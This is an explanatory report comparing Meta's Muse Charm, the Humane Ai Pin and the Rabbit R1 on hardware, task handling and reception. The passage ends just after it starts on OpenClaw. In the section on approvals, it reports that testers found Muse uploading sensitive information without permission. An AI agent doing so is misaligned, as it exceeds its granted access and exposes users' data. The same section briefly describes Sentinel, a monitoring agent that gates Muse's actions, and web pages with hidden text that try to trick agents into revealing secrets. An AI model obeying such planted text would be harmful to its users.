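# Meta's Muse Charm compared with the Humane Ai Pin, the Rabbit R1 and other dedicated AI gadgets

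## What is a dedicated AI gadget, and which ones are compared here?

The Muse Charm is a pocket-sized device that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began selling in the United States in December 2026 for $299. It gives its owner quick access to Muse, Meta's AI agent. Two start-ups tried something similar in 2024, Humane with the Ai Pin, a small computer that clips to clothing, and Rabbit with the R1, a bright orange handheld. All three are dedicated AI gadgets, meaning devices that a company sells mainly to give access to an AI assistant. Phones, watches and smart glasses do not count even when they offer the same assistant, because people buy them for other reasons too. A dedicated gadget can still have other functions. The Ai Pin could make phone calls and the R1 could stream music, but neither company expected anyone to buy its device for those features.

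An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, such as placing an order, as well as answering questions. For example, it can recommend a restaurant, as a chatbot would, then open the booking site, fill in the form and ask the user to confirm. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as an agent that can open a browser, complete forms and keep working after the user closes the app, and that asks for approval before sending an email or buying something. Rabbit also promised an agent. The features Humane listed at launch were closer to those of an older kind of assistant, with web search, translation, help writing messages and a summary of the inbox.

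### Why the computing happens elsewhere

These devices do very little of the heavy computing themselves. The owner presses a button and speaks, the gadget sends the request over Wi-Fi or a mobile network, and a model in a data centre works out what to do. The answer comes back as speech or a few words on a screen.

One reason is the size of the models. Muse runs on a model called Muse Spark, and Meta lets developers download a related model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Even compressed to half a byte each, these parameters would take up about 408 gigabytes. The R1 has four gigabytes of memory, according to the specification in Rabbit's *introducing r1, a pocket companion that moves AI from words to action*. Rabbit presented doing most of the computation in data centres as a benefit to the buyer, because the device needs no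 bulky or expensive processor and uses little power. Dezeen's *Rabbit reimagines the digital experience with AI-powered R1 device* pointed to a drawback, the water and electricity that the data centres use.

Agents also need to run outside the gadget, because a task such as watching the price of a flight may take days and has to continue while the gadget is switched off or out of range. Muse therefore works on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in a data centre, which Meta reserves for one user and which has its own browser. The Ai Pin did somewhat more processing on the device. TechCrunch reported that an onboard chip processed data from its camera and sensors, but Humane relied on Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for its AI models.

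The device in the owner's hand is mostly a microphone, a speaker, a camera and a radio, which keeps it small and fairly cheap to build. Any other device with those parts can reach the same agent. Muse already has an app that lets people check or approve tasks from a watch running Google's Wear OS while the work goes on in the cloud (Horne, 2026, *Meta says Muse could expand to watches and a phone-like device*).

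### The case for a separate device, and the objection to it

The makers' main argument is that their gadgets take fewer steps to use than a phone. McKay (2024), in *A first look at rabbit Inc's AI-Powered r1*, reported a complaint by Jesse Lyu, Rabbit's founder and chief executive, that phone users hunt through pages and folders for the right app and then find "endless buttons to click". Lyu blamed the app-based operating system rather than the phone itself. According to a TechCrunch passage quoted in ETCentric's *CES*, a phone user takes out the phone, unlocks it, finds the app, opens it and works through its menus, whereas an R1 owner presses a button and asks for a car to the museum. The writer added "so laborious!" to the phone steps, which suggests that the saving looked small to a sceptic.

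Humane (2023) made the same case for the Ai Pin, saying its software would remove any need to download, manage or launch apps. Meta promises "No apps to open" on the Charm's product page. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the device's unveiling that it would be "by far the fastest way to talk to your Muse" for anyone not wearing smart glasses (Fried, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions*). The argument holds only if the agent usually gets requests right, because giving a spoken order and then having to fix it on a phone takes more steps than using the app would have.

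Humane most emphasized a second benefit, less time looking at screens. Its co-founder Imran Chaudhri previewed the device in May 2023 in a TED talk called "The Disappearing Computer", and the finished Ai Pin had no screen, only a laser that projected text onto the wearer's palm. The R1 and the Charm both have touchscreens, so Rabbit and Meta instead pitch them as a way to escape the phone and its temptations. Rabbit described phones as all-encompassing entertainment devices and said the R1 could "cut through distractions", while Meta invites buyers to leave the phone behind.

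Independence from Apple and Google matters more to the makers of these gadgets than to their customers. The two companies control the operating systems and main app stores on which nearly every phone assistant depends, so an assistant that runs as an app must follow their rules. Meta has long wanted to escape those systems with a platform of its own, according to Reuters' *Meta’s Charm gadget carries CEO Zuckerberg’s big AI ambitions* (2026). Siegler (2026), in *Third Time's a Muse Charm*, traces its attempts: a failed Facebook phone built by HTC, the $2 billion purchase of the headset maker Oculus in 2014, and smart glasses that sold better but still needed a phone. According to Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), even the change of name from Facebook to Meta was part of that effort. The Charm depends less on a phone than the glasses do because it has its own operating system and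 mobile connection, but the owner still needs an iPhone or an Android phone with the Muse app to set it up, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget*.

Rabbit instead tried to avoid depending on a custom connection to each service. It said its "large action model" would operate apps and websites for the user through the same screens that people use.

The usual objection to dedicated AI gadgets is that a phone can run the same assistant. The phone has a bigger screen, and its owner has already paid for it and carries it anyway. Siegler argues that a Mac, an iPhone or an Apple Watch is better at everything the Charm can do. The objection is stronger against Meta than it was against the start-ups Humane and Rabbit, which sold their assistants together with the hardware. Anyone who wanted Humane's assistant had to buy the pin, although ChatGPT was already available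 on phones. Meta, by contrast, released Muse on iPhones, Android phones and the web almost three months before the Charm went on sale, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* quotes the company's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as expecting the free tier to be enough for the vast majority of users.

Meta does not really dispute this. Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, describes a "constellation" of devices around one agent, with some people wearing glasses and others preferring something they can hold or strap to a wrist. In that case, the Charm only has to suit some of Muse's users. Despite the criticism of the hardware, Siegler does not call it a dud, and considers its reliance on voice and its own mobile connection its most interesting features.

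Mark Gurman of Bloomberg offers a bolder defence. After trying the Charm, he concluded that agents will soon displace many touch-based apps, with exceptions such as video and games. Hackett (2026) quotes his argument in *I'll Eat My HomeView*, using the headline to mock the idea that the public will see the iPhone as outdated within five years. But Gurman was urging Apple to rethink the iPhone's software. If agents do replace apps, they can do so on a phone, and its owner will still not need a second device. The gadget makers have to show that a button on a keychain or a lapel improves on the phone in the same person's pocket enough to be worth buying, charging and remembering to carry.

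### The three devices

**The Ai Pin.** Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, a married couple, founded Humane after long careers at Apple, where Chaudhri had been a designer for 20 years and Bongiorno a director of software engineering. By the launch they had raised $230 million, and TechCrunch named OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as the largest shareholder. They promised that the pin would interpret foreign languages, identify food, search the web and answer messages in the wearer's own tone, all without a phone nearby. TechCrunch reported that Humane believed the pin could one day replace the smartphone. Domus' *Humane reveals the AI Pin, its first post-smartphone device* already treated it as a full alternative, but questioned whether people would give up their phones for a voice interface or talk to a device on their lapel in public. Humane discontinued the pin in February 2025.

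**The R1.** Lyu had earlier founded Raven Tech, a maker of conversational software that the Chinese company Baidu bought. Rabbit, based in Santa Monica, had $30 million in funding when it introduced the R1, and it hired the Swedish firm Teenage Engineering to design the case. Rabbit promised that the R1 would order groceries, book a ride or plan a whole holiday, and that owners would later be able to teach it new tasks by demonstration. McKay wrote that the R1 was meant to replace smartphones, but Dezeen quotes Lyu as saying, "We did not build Rabbit R1 to replace your phone," and Rabbit called it a "companion device".

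**The Charm.** Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts Dedicated ‘Charm’ Device for Using Muse AI* (2026) credits the Charm to Meta's AI group and a new design lab under Alan Dye, Apple's former head of interface design. Dye's colleague Billy Sorrentino, also from Apple, leads the studio that designed it. According to Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026), the studio's first recruits started only in February 2026, and they turned a 3D-printed experiment into a product in less than a year. Meta sells the Charm as a companion to its glasses and the Muse app. The device can work away from a phone, but Meta does not present it as a phone replacement.

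### Chronology

The launch dates are firm, but for the two older devices "shipped" can mean either leaving the factory or reaching customers. Humane planned for its pins to leave the factory at the end of March 2024 and reach the first customers on 11 April (McKay, *Humane Founders Share Exciting Updates on AI Pin Shipping and Features*). Rabbit had promised to start shipping in late March, which it met only in the sense that the first batch was due to leave the factory on 31 March, with more than three weeks of transport and customs still ahead (BGR, *The Exciting New Rabbit r1 AI Gadget Starts Shipping Next Week*, 2024). The first buyers collected theirs at a party in a New York hotel on 23 April (Tom's Guide, 2024). More than 300 customers attended, according to Rabbit's *quarterly update* (2024).

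Orders for the Muse Charm opened on 1 December, according to a MacRumors report from that day quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Muse Charm*. Bell (2026) confirms the date in *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*. The MacRumors report gave the launch date as 3 December, which is when the device reached Meta's own stores, according to TechSpot.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 November 2023 | Humane announces the Ai Pin; US orders open a week later, on 16 November |
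| 9 January 2024 | Rabbit introduces the R1 during the CES trade fair in Las Vegas and opens pre-orders |
| 11 April 2024 | Humane's date for the first Ai Pin deliveries |
| 23 April 2024 | First buyers collect the R1 in New York |
| 8 September 2026 | Meta launches Muse in the United States |
| 23 September 2026 | Zuckerberg shows the Charm at Meta Connect, the company's annual conference |
| 1 December 2026 | US orders for the Charm open |
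| 3 December 2026 | The Charm reaches Meta's stores |

The first Charms came more than two and a half years after the first R1s, and AI models improved a great deal in that time. Differences in how well the devices work may therefore be due as much to better models as to the devices' design.

### Points of comparison

This report compares the three devices on hardware, dependence on an agent, price, how they are sold and reception. Hardware covers what the device can do by itself and what it still needs a phone for. Dependence on an agent means how useful the device remains when the agent fails or when the owner refuses it access to email, calendar or payment. Price includes the mobile service as well as the device, since Humane charged a monthly subscription and Meta includes only the first year of service. How a device is sold affects what can be inferred from early demand, because a company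 that releases few units can sell out without having many customers.

Of the five points of comparison, reception has the most uneven evidence. Reviewers and owners have been able to judge the Ai Pin and the R1 since 2024. The Charm has been on sale for only days, which is long enough for first impressions but too short to show whether people will keep carrying it.

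## What hardware does each device have, and what can it do without a phone?

The Ai Pin, the R1 and the Charm each have a microphone, a speaker, at least one camera and a mobile connection, so each can reach its assistant without a phone. They differ most in how they show text and in whether they can make phone calls. Only the Ai Pin had its own phone number, while the R1 and the Charm use the mobile network just for data.

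The figures below for the two older devices come from Humane and Rabbit. The Charm's camera resolutions come from Meta's launch announcement, as reported in KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse Charm* (2026), and its screen size and water resistance come from TechSpot. Neither KBY Technologies nor TechSpot lists the Charm's weight.

| | Ai Pin | R1 | Charm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and weight | 47.5 × 44.5 mm, up to 15 mm thick; 34 g, plus about 20 g for the magnetic battery | 78 × 78 × 13 mm; 115 g | About the size of an AirPods case |
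| How carried | On clothing, held by a magnet | In a pocket or the hand | In a pocket, or strapped to a bag or keys |
| Display | Green laser projector | 2.88-inch touchscreen | OLED touchscreen of about 2 inches |
| Controls | Touchpad, voice, hand gestures | Talk button, scroll wheel, voice | Side button, voice, touchscreen |
| Cameras | One, 13 megapixels | One, 8 megapixels, rotating | Front 5 megapixels, rear 9 megapixels |
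| Battery life claimed | All day, by swapping batteries | All day | Up to 24 hours |
| Battery life in use | A few hours per battery | A few hours at launch, even when idle | Too new for long-term tests |
| Mobile connection | 4G on T-Mobile's network | 4G, with the owner's own SIM card | 5G from Verizon, in the US only |
| Water resistance | Not waterproof | Not waterproof | IP54: rain and splashes |
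| Unlocking | Passcode, entered with hand movements | No fingerprint reader | Fingerprint sensor |
| Ordinary calls and texts | Yes | No | No |

### The Ai Pin's battery and projector

The Ai Pin came in two pieces. The computer sat on the outside of a shirt or jacket, a flat battery went inside the garment, and magnets held the two together through the cloth. The inner battery, which Humane called a booster, wirelessly charged a smaller one in the computer. Humane supplied two boosters, so the wearer could swap an empty one for a full one without turning the pin off. Together the two pieces weighed about 55 grams, enough to drag on a thin T-shirt. The pin also came with a charging case, which Humane later recalled.

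The front of the pin was a touchpad. The wearer held one finger on it to speak to the assistant, held two fingers to translate a conversation, and tapped twice with two fingers to take a photo. The pin had no wake word, so the wearer had to touch it for every request.

To read something, the wearer held an open palm in front of the pin. A sensor located the hand, and a laser projected green text and icons onto the skin. Tilting the hand moved between options, touching thumb to finger selected one, and closing the hand went back. The wearer also used the projected display to enter a passcode, moving the palm nearer to the pin or further away to run through the digits and pinching to choose each one. The pin locked itself when taken off, so the wearer had to enter the passcode each time they put it back on.

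*Humane AI Pin review* (Pierce, 2024) found the projection close to invisible in bright light. Its single colour had to show up in sunlight on an uneven, skin-coloured surface. A brighter laser would have drained the battery faster and produced more heat in a sealed case resting against the wearer's chest.

Mickle and Griffith (2024) reported in the New York Times article *"This Is Going to Be Painful"* that Humane employees had worried about how much power the pin's laser used and how hot it made the device. Before demonstrations to investors and partners, executives often chilled the pin on ice packs so it would run longer. This can be normal with an early prototype, but the finished product still overheated, and reviewers had to stop and wait for it to cool.

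These faults made one another worse. The pin could show text only with its projector, and using the projector for long drained the battery and warmed the case. Outdoors, where a phone-free device should be most useful, the wearer mostly had to rely on the speaker.

### The R1's screen, wheel and camera

The R1 avoided the projector's problems by using an ordinary screen. The owner holds down a side button while speaking, then releases it, and the R1 shows the answer as text and reads it aloud. A motor turns its single camera to face the owner or the scene ahead, and hides the lens when the camera is off. The Charm uses two cameras to cover the same directions, but has no moving parts to wear out.

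At launch, the R1's touchscreen worked mainly for the on-screen keyboard, which owners needed for tasks such as entering a Wi-Fi password. They moved through menus by turning the scroll wheel and pressing the talk button, and tapping a menu item did nothing. The wheel suits short lists but is slow for long ones, and most buyers were used to tapping phone screens. Rabbit redesigned the software around touch in rabbitOS 2, released in September 2025.

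Early owners of the R1 also found that its battery emptied within hours even when they were not using the device. The battery holds 1,000 milliamp-hours, roughly a quarter to a third of the capacity of a typical phone battery in 2024, but that should still have been enough for a device with a small screen that spends most of the day in a pocket. On 30 April 2024, a week after the first buyers collected their R1s, Rabbit released an update that it said made the battery last up to five times longer when idle.

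An improvement of that size, with no change to the battery, suggests that software caused much of the drain. Humane could gain less from more efficient software, because the pin's laser still needed power and its case still had to shed the heat.

### What the Charm adds

Telecompaper's *Meta launches Muse Charm AI dongle in US with Verizon* describes the Charm as a small, rounded square that can be carried in a pocket or on a chain. The Charm's screen measures about 2 inches diagonally and has roughly half the area of the R1's 2.88-inch screen.

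That screen can show a few lines of text, even if the Muse character fills it most of the time. Meta's product page shows it displaying a weekend forecast, notes from a meeting in progress, and an offer to book a cheaper flight to Rome. KBY Technologies, however, writes that the character fills the whole screen, and the MacRumors report quoted by Tsai likewise says the touchscreen is for the mascot, with voice as the main way to control the device.

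The cameras let the user show Muse something instead of describing it. They capture an image only when the user asks for a photo or taps the screen, according to Meta's announcement as quoted by KBY Technologies.

The Charm's fingerprint sensor is a clear improvement on the Ai Pin's passcode. It takes about a second and works in any light, while the pin's wearer had to hold a palm steady and pick out digits one at a time. Quick unlocking matters because the Charm can make purchases and, as TechSpot notes, is small enough to misplace. TechSpot also reports that Meta sells cases and straps for attaching it to a bag or keys.

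A device on the outside of a bag will get rained on. In the IP54 rating, the 5 means that harmful amounts of dust can't get in, and the 4 means that the device withstands splashes from any direction. The rating doesn't cover immersion, such as being dropped in a sink or going through the wash.

Meta says the Charm's battery lasts up to 24 hours, depending on settings and use. Meta advertises the device both for short questions and for recording meetings, which need very different amounts of power. A Charm that answers a few short questions is idle most of the day, while one that records a two-hour meeting has to keep its microphones on throughout and may also be sending data over 5G. Standby time is also worth checking separately, because during its first week the R1 lost its charge even when no one was speaking to it.

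### Correcting one message on each device

Suppose the owner wants to tell a friend "I'll be there at seven fifteen", but the assistant hears "seven fifty". The owner has to notice the mistake, correct it and send the message.

To text a friend with the Ai Pin, the wearer held a finger on the touchpad, named the friend and dictated the message. The pin could read its draft aloud, but one wrong syllable could be hard to catch on a noisy street, and strangers might overhear. The wearer could also read the draft projected onto a raised hand, if the light allowed. The pin had no keyboard, so correcting a mistake such as a wrong time meant speaking again and checking the new draft. The pin could then send the text to any phone.

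The R1 was better for checking the words. Its owner could ask for a draft, see "7:50" on the screen at once, and turn the device on its side to type a correction on the keyboard. But the R1 launched without text messaging, so the owner had to take out a phone and enter the message there to send it.

The Charm cannot send an ordinary text either, but according to Telecompaper, Muse can draft an email and asks for approval before sending it. If the draft appears on the screen, the owner can spot a mistake such as a wrong time. Voice is the main input, so the owner would naturally correct it by pressing the button again and saying "fifteen, not fifty". That should work well for one line, but an email of several paragraphs would be awkward to check on a 2-inch screen, and the owner might prefer to open it in the Muse app on a phone.

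A screen helps most with mistakes the owner can't hear. "Sean" and "Shawn" sound identical when read aloud, as do "their" and "there", so an owner who only listens to a draft won't notice a wrong spelling. Reading is also faster and more private than listening. The Charm can connect to Bluetooth headphones, which make listening private, but the owner has to carry them too.

### What works with no phone nearby

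The Ai Pin was the most independent of the three. The owner set it up through a website, and it had its own number for calls and texts over the mobile network. It could also answer questions, translate speech, take photos and play music, although at launch it could not set a timer. It could not share the number of the owner's existing phone, so calls to that number still went to the phone unless the owner had set up call forwarding, and texts from the pin came from a number that friends did not recognize. All of these functions stopped working when Humane discontinued the pin.

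An R1 owner can also set up the device without a phone, using a web account on a computer. Away from Wi-Fi, the R1 needs a SIM card with a data plan, which the owner has to arrange. When connected, it can answer questions, describe what the camera sees, translate speech, record voice notes and stream music. It cannot make ordinary phone calls or receive texts.

The Charm needs a phone for setup. According to GeekRadar's *Meta’s $299 Muse Charm can leave your phone behind after setup* (2026), which draws on Meta's help pages, the owner must sign in to two apps with the same account. The Meta AI app pairs the device over Bluetooth, connects it to Wi-Fi and manages its settings. The Muse app manages the agent's preferences and connected apps. The Charm will not work until the owner has completed setup in both apps, which requires Wi-Fi and cannot be done over 5G alone.

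After that, the phone can stay at home. The Charm uses Wi-Fi where it can and Verizon's network elsewhere. If neither is available, it can connect over Bluetooth through the paired phone, if the phone is nearby and online. Without any of these connections, the owner cannot reach Muse.

A Muse Charm owner with Verizon coverage can ask questions, take notes in a meeting, set reminders, manage a calendar, receive price alerts and approve purchases. The owner must first activate Verizon's service by setting up a carrier account in the Meta AI app. GeekRadar reports that speeds may fall after a monthly limit that Meta has not specified. The mobile service works only in the United States, so an owner travelling abroad would need Wi-Fi or a phone.

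The Charm's connection carries only data, so it cannot make ordinary calls, send or receive text messages, or call the emergency services. A watch with its own mobile plan can make emergency calls. Without a phone, the Charm's owner can still ask Muse to move a meeting or look up a bus. For someone who wants to be reachable without a phone, the Charm offers less than the Ai Pin did in 2024.

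## How does each device carry out a request?

Ordering dinner is a harder test of an assistant than answering a question. The software has to recognize the spoken order correctly, identify the restaurant and dish the owner means, log in to the owner's account with a delivery service, fill a basket, get permission to spend money and report back. When Rabbit introduced the R1 in January 2024, Lyu used this example, asking the device for a pizza and saying the most popular option would do.

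The table compares how each device handles a dinner order. It shows the two older devices as they worked at launch, and the Charm's column is based on Meta's description of Muse.

| Step | Ai Pin | R1 | Charm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking the order | Finger held on the touchpad | Talk button held down | Side button pressed |
| Interpreting it | Language model, reached through Humane's servers | Language model, reached through Rabbit's servers | Muse, on the user's virtual machine |
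| Reaching the restaurant | No delivery service available | DoorDash, in a browser on Rabbit's servers | A connected app, or a browser on the virtual machine |
| Approval | Never reached | Confirmation on the R1 | Request for approval before payment |
| Payment | Never reached | Card saved in the DoorDash account | Card number that works once |
| Result | Spoken reply | Order details on the screen | Message from Muse |

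### The Ai Pin could understand an order but not place one

Humane built the pin's operating system, Cosmos, on Android, but replaced apps with a software layer called the Ai Bus, which sorted requests. Questions about history went to a language model, questions about the day's news to a web search, "call my sister" to the phone function, and song requests to the streaming service Tidal. The wearer did not choose between these services and often could not tell which one had handled a request.

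The Humane Ai Pin could record a dinner order and send it over T-Mobile's network, and a language model could interpret it. But the pin could not place the order, because Humane had not connected the Ai Bus to a delivery company. The wearer could ask for ideas about what to eat, or call the restaurant to order.

Rides and shopping had the same problem. In Humane's November 2023 launch film, Chaudhri held up a book, asked what it cost online and told the pin to buy it, but the pins that reached customers in April 2024 could not shop.

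The cause was the design of the Ai Bus as much as a lack of time. On a phone, thousands of companies write their own apps and pay to connect their services to customers. Humane had removed the apps, so it had to arrange and maintain each connection itself, and as a start-up with few users, it had little to offer a delivery company in return.

The pin was also slow at the things it could do. Reviewers often waited several seconds for an answer, and sometimes got an error message instead. A spoken question had to be sent over the mobile network, converted to text and passed to the right service, which might search the web before replying. The reply then had to be converted to speech. Questions about something in front of the camera took longer still, because the pin had to upload a picture first. A phone app can hide some of this delay by showing words as the model produces them, but the pin's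 wearer heard nothing while waiting and could not tell whether the answer was slow or the request had failed.

Humane switched to OpenAI's faster GPT-4o model in May 2024, within weeks of the first deliveries. This reduced the time spent generating each answer, but the delays before and after that step remained.

A fluent answer could also be wrong. In the same launch film, the pin named Australia and East Timor as the best places to see the total solar eclipse of April 2024, which crossed North America. A user can check a spoken answer before acting on it, but if software acts on its own mistake, by ordering the wrong food for example, the user may not find out until the order arrives.

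### What Rabbit said the large action model would do

Rabbit designed its large action model to operate websites as a person would, in an attempt to avoid Humane's problem with connecting to other companies' services. Programs usually exchange data through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that a company publishes so that other software can use its service. An assistant can order through a delivery company's API only if the company offers one and allows that use.

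According to the research description Rabbit published with the R1, the system would learn from demonstrations. It would record the screens and actions as a person carried out a task in an app, and use the recording to build a description of what each part of the interface was for. It could then repeat the task with different details. Rabbit called the method neuro-symbolic, meaning it combined neural networks, the technology behind language models, with explicit rules that a programmer can read.

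Rabbit said its system would learn from watching someone complete a task. If someone demonstrated how to order a pizza, it would learn which button adds food to the basket and still recognize that button after a redesign. A simple recording of click positions would fail as soon as the site moved a button. A separate language model would interpret the spoken request and give the action model a clear instruction.

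This claim was ambitious for January 2024, when language models could write a convincing plan for ordering a pizza but could not reliably carry it out on a live website.

### Ordering through the R1 at launch

The first R1s worked with four outside services: DoorDash for food, Uber for rides, Spotify for music and Midjourney for generating images. For general questions, Rabbit relied on other companies' language models and on the AI search company Perplexity.

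Before ordering, the owner had to link a DoorDash account through Rabbit's web portal, the rabbithole. Choosing DoorDash there opened a browser on one of Rabbit's servers, which the portal showed live. The owner typed a password into DoorDash's login page in that browser. DoorDash then issued a session cookie, a small file that keeps a browser logged in, and Rabbit kept the session for later orders.

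Rabbit emphasized that it did not store passwords. This protected owners who had used the same password elsewhere, but anyone who controls a live session can do most of what the account's owner can until the session expires.

To order, the owner held down the talk button and named a dish or restaurant. Rabbit's servers turned the speech into text, a language model picked out the details, and software operated DoorDash's website in the remote browser. The R1 showed what it had found and asked the owner to confirm before placing the order.

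Rabbit didn't need an API because its software used the website, but this created other ways to fail. DoorDash could end the session and require a new login, which the owner could complete only in the rabbithole. A test meant to block bots could stop the software. The software also had to wait for each page to load, as a person would. Reviewers in the first weeks reported that food orders and rides often stalled or failed.

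### Did the large action model exist at launch?

On 30 April 2024 the website Android Authority reported that it had installed the R1's main software, an Android app, on a Google Pixel phone and got it to answer questions. Lyu replied that the R1 was not an Android app, because Rabbit's operating system and its large action model ran in the cloud. He said an unofficial copy of the app could not use them properly.

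The R1's app was a fairly simple front end, which undermined the case for buying separate hardware. But testing the front end could not show what Rabbit's servers did with a request.

The second accusation was about the servers. In May 2024 the software engineer Emily Shepherd examined code said to have come from Rabbit and reported that the four services ran on scripts written with Playwright, a free Microsoft tool that developers mainly use to test websites. A programmer writes a list of instructions, such as waiting for the search box, typing in a name and clicking the first result, and Playwright carries them out in a browser. The YouTube investigator Coffeezilla brought Shepherd's claim to a much larger audience.

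Finding Playwright in the code would not show whether a model chooses each click, because even an agent with an excellent model needs a tool to press the buttons, and Playwright is a sensible choice. A model that examines the page and picks a button may cope with an unfamiliar page. Shepherd instead reported finding sequences that a programmer had fixed in advance. Software that works this way has learned nothing about DoorDash, and someone at Rabbit must rewrite the script when the site changes.

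Rabbit denied that its technology was fake and still said that the large action model ran in its data centres. It did not release the model for outsiders to test, which would have been the simplest way to answer the charge.

The leaked code is imperfect evidence because outsiders could not establish whether it was complete. But the R1's behaviour fits Shepherd's account. It launched with only four services, and owners could not teach it a fifth. A system that could learn any interface from a few demonstrations should not have been so limited, so the launch services more likely ran on scripts. Rabbit may still have been developing a more general system, as its later releases suggest.

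### How the R1 has changed

In October 2024 Rabbit released a general web agent called LAM playground. The owner gave it a goal, and it opened a browser in the cloud, examined the page, chose an action and checked the result. The owner could watch this in the rabbithole. The agent could try a restaurant's own website, so a dinner order no longer depended on a script for DoorDash.

An agent that chooses every step is more flexible than a script, but slower. If an order takes 20 steps and the model needs five seconds for each, the order takes 100 seconds, and most people could place it faster on a phone.

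Small errors also add up. Suppose the agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. Its chance of completing all 20 steps is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, so about one dinner request in three fails. At 99.5 percent per step, the chance rises to about 90 percent, so a modest improvement in the model can cut the failure rate from about one in three to one in ten. Real agents detect and correct some of their mistakes, which raises the chance of success further.

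In November 2024, Rabbit released a test version of teach mode to all R1 owners. The owner carried out a task in a browser inside the rabbithole, added notes explaining the steps, and saved the result as a lesson that the R1 could repeat on request. For example, someone who ordered the same lunch every Friday could teach the R1 the order once. This was the closest Rabbit had come to its original promise, made ten months earlier. A lesson could still fail if the restaurant had sold out of the dish or the site showed a new pop-up.

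Rabbit later offered a more capable agent, called intern, which owners could also use in a web browser. In September 2025, the touch-based rabbitOS 2 arranged the R1's functions as a stack of cards and added "creations", small programs that the agent writes from a spoken description. An owner can ask for a simple game or a tip calculator, for example, and run it on the device.

By 2026 the R1 had become a front end to several cloud systems. Language models answer its questions, a web agent handles longer tasks, and another tool builds the creations. Early that year Rabbit also let owners connect the R1 to OpenClaw, a third-party, open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. The R1 then supplies the agent's microphone and screen.

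### Ordering through the Charm

Muse began as a text service. In September, Axios compared its interface to a thread of text messages. The Muse app gained real-time speech on 5 November, less than a month before the Charm went on sale. According to Meta's press release *Give Your Muse a Voice* (WebWire), the user can keep talking while Muse works on a task in the background. Rijo (2026) listed smart glasses and the Charm as the next devices to get the feature in *Meta's Muse gains voice and avatars in the US*.

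Delays are easier to tolerate when a device works in the background. The Ai Pin's wearer had to wait for a reply before continuing the conversation. With the Charm, the user can make a request and put the device away, and Muse can send a message when it has something to show. A two-minute wait that would annoy someone watching a web agent on a screen hardly matters to a user who is walking home.

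Suppose the owner presses the button and says, "Get me something vegetarian from the Thai place, for seven o'clock." The Charm sends the request to Muse on the owner's virtual machine, which also holds the owner's data. Muse may already know which Thai restaurant the owner means. Meta (2026) says Muse remembers details a person has mentioned only once, and gives the example of friends' dietary restrictions before a dinner party. This memory lets the owner say less, but Muse may also use a wrong detail that wasn't in the spoken request, such as an old address.

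Muse then has two main ways to reach the restaurant. It can use a suitable app, if the user has linked one, or fill in the order form in the browser on its virtual machine. The user can watch that browser, as R1 owners could with Rabbit's. Muse can also make some phone calls. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that it can call customer service for a user.

The browser route has the same weakness as Rabbit's approach, because the website's owner may not want automated customers. Axios reports that the restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A more capable model can't solve that problem. Connected apps are safer in this respect when the service has agreed to the connection.

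Muse can pay with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a card number that works for one purchase, so the restaurant's website never receives the real one. This limits the damage if someone steals the number later, but it doesn't help if the order is for the wrong dish. Link also offers free returns and cover for lost or damaged goods on eligible purchases, although returns are of little use for a meal that arrives cold.

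Meta promoted the Charm through Muse's ability to shop. According to TechSpot, users could ask Muse to buy them one, and the agent would order it in the chat.

### Who decides when Muse must ask

A second agent, called Sentinel, controls what Muse can do outside its virtual machine. It runs on the same machine, but Meta says it has separated the two at the system level, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. For each proposed action, Sentinel can allow it, block it or ask the user. It would normally let Muse open the Thai restaurant's menu without asking, but would ask the user before Muse paid for the meal.

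The division is useful because an agent can be wrong about what it has permission to do. Muse might misread a web page and conclude that the user has already agreed to a purchase. If Muse alone decided when to ask, it could then make the purchase without checking with the user. Sentinel is also an AI agent, so it can make mistakes too. Before launch, Meta employees testing Muse reported that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission, according to NDTV (2026), citing internal posts seen by Reuters.

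Users set the limits in advance. They can let Muse read their email but not send any, and they can restrict a permission to one service, task, transaction or period of time. Muse can also log in to a website without having access to the password, which is stored separately. This prevents Muse from revealing the password to a web page, which may contain hidden text designed to trick an agent into disclosing secrets.

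To avoid asking for approval too often, Muse goes ahead with lower-risk actions that the user has already authorized and asks only about more sensitive ones. Meta executives told Axios that people who face constant requests start approving them by reflex. A dinner order might involve opening a site, logging in, choosing a dish, entering an address and paying, and few people would still be reading carefully by the fifth request. The drawback of Muse's approach is that the user does not see every choice as Muse makes it.

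The owner can catch a mistake at the approval step only if the Charm shows the relevant detail. If it shows the restaurant and the total, the owner can notice that an order costs $80 instead of $18. The owner won't notice that the order is going to last year's address unless the Charm shows the address too, and a 2-inch screen has little room for it. Muse keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, but a long record is easier to read on a phone than on the Charm.

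An agent that works in the background may also need the owner's approval while the Charm is at the bottom of a bag. A price alert can wait until the owner finds the device, but a restaurant's kitchen may close before the owner approves a food order.

The older devices had simpler versions of this step. The pin's wearer could check a message before sending it, and R1 owners confirmed their orders. The R1 needed fewer rules because its owner was usually present for the whole task. Muse can act hours after the last conversation, so Meta had to decide beforehand which actions Muse could take without the user.

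### The models behind Muse

Six days before Muse launched in September, Meta released version 1.3 of Muse Spark, the model behind the agent, and said it was much better at coding and agent tasks. Wang said the update would help prepare for personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

Muse may have since moved to a newer model. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) presented two models as the company's most capable and said Meta had built them for personal and professional agent tasks. Meta can change the model in its data centres without altering the Charm, as Humane did when it gave the pin GPT-4o. Owners can get improvements without buying new hardware, but the agent may not behave as it did a month earlier.

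### What Muse takes from OpenClaw

Muse resembles OpenClaw, the agent that R1 owners can now connect to their devices. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in late 2025 as free software that people could install on their own computers and instruct through ordinary chat apps. It became popular with programmers because it could act on email, files and websites, and kept working between conversations.

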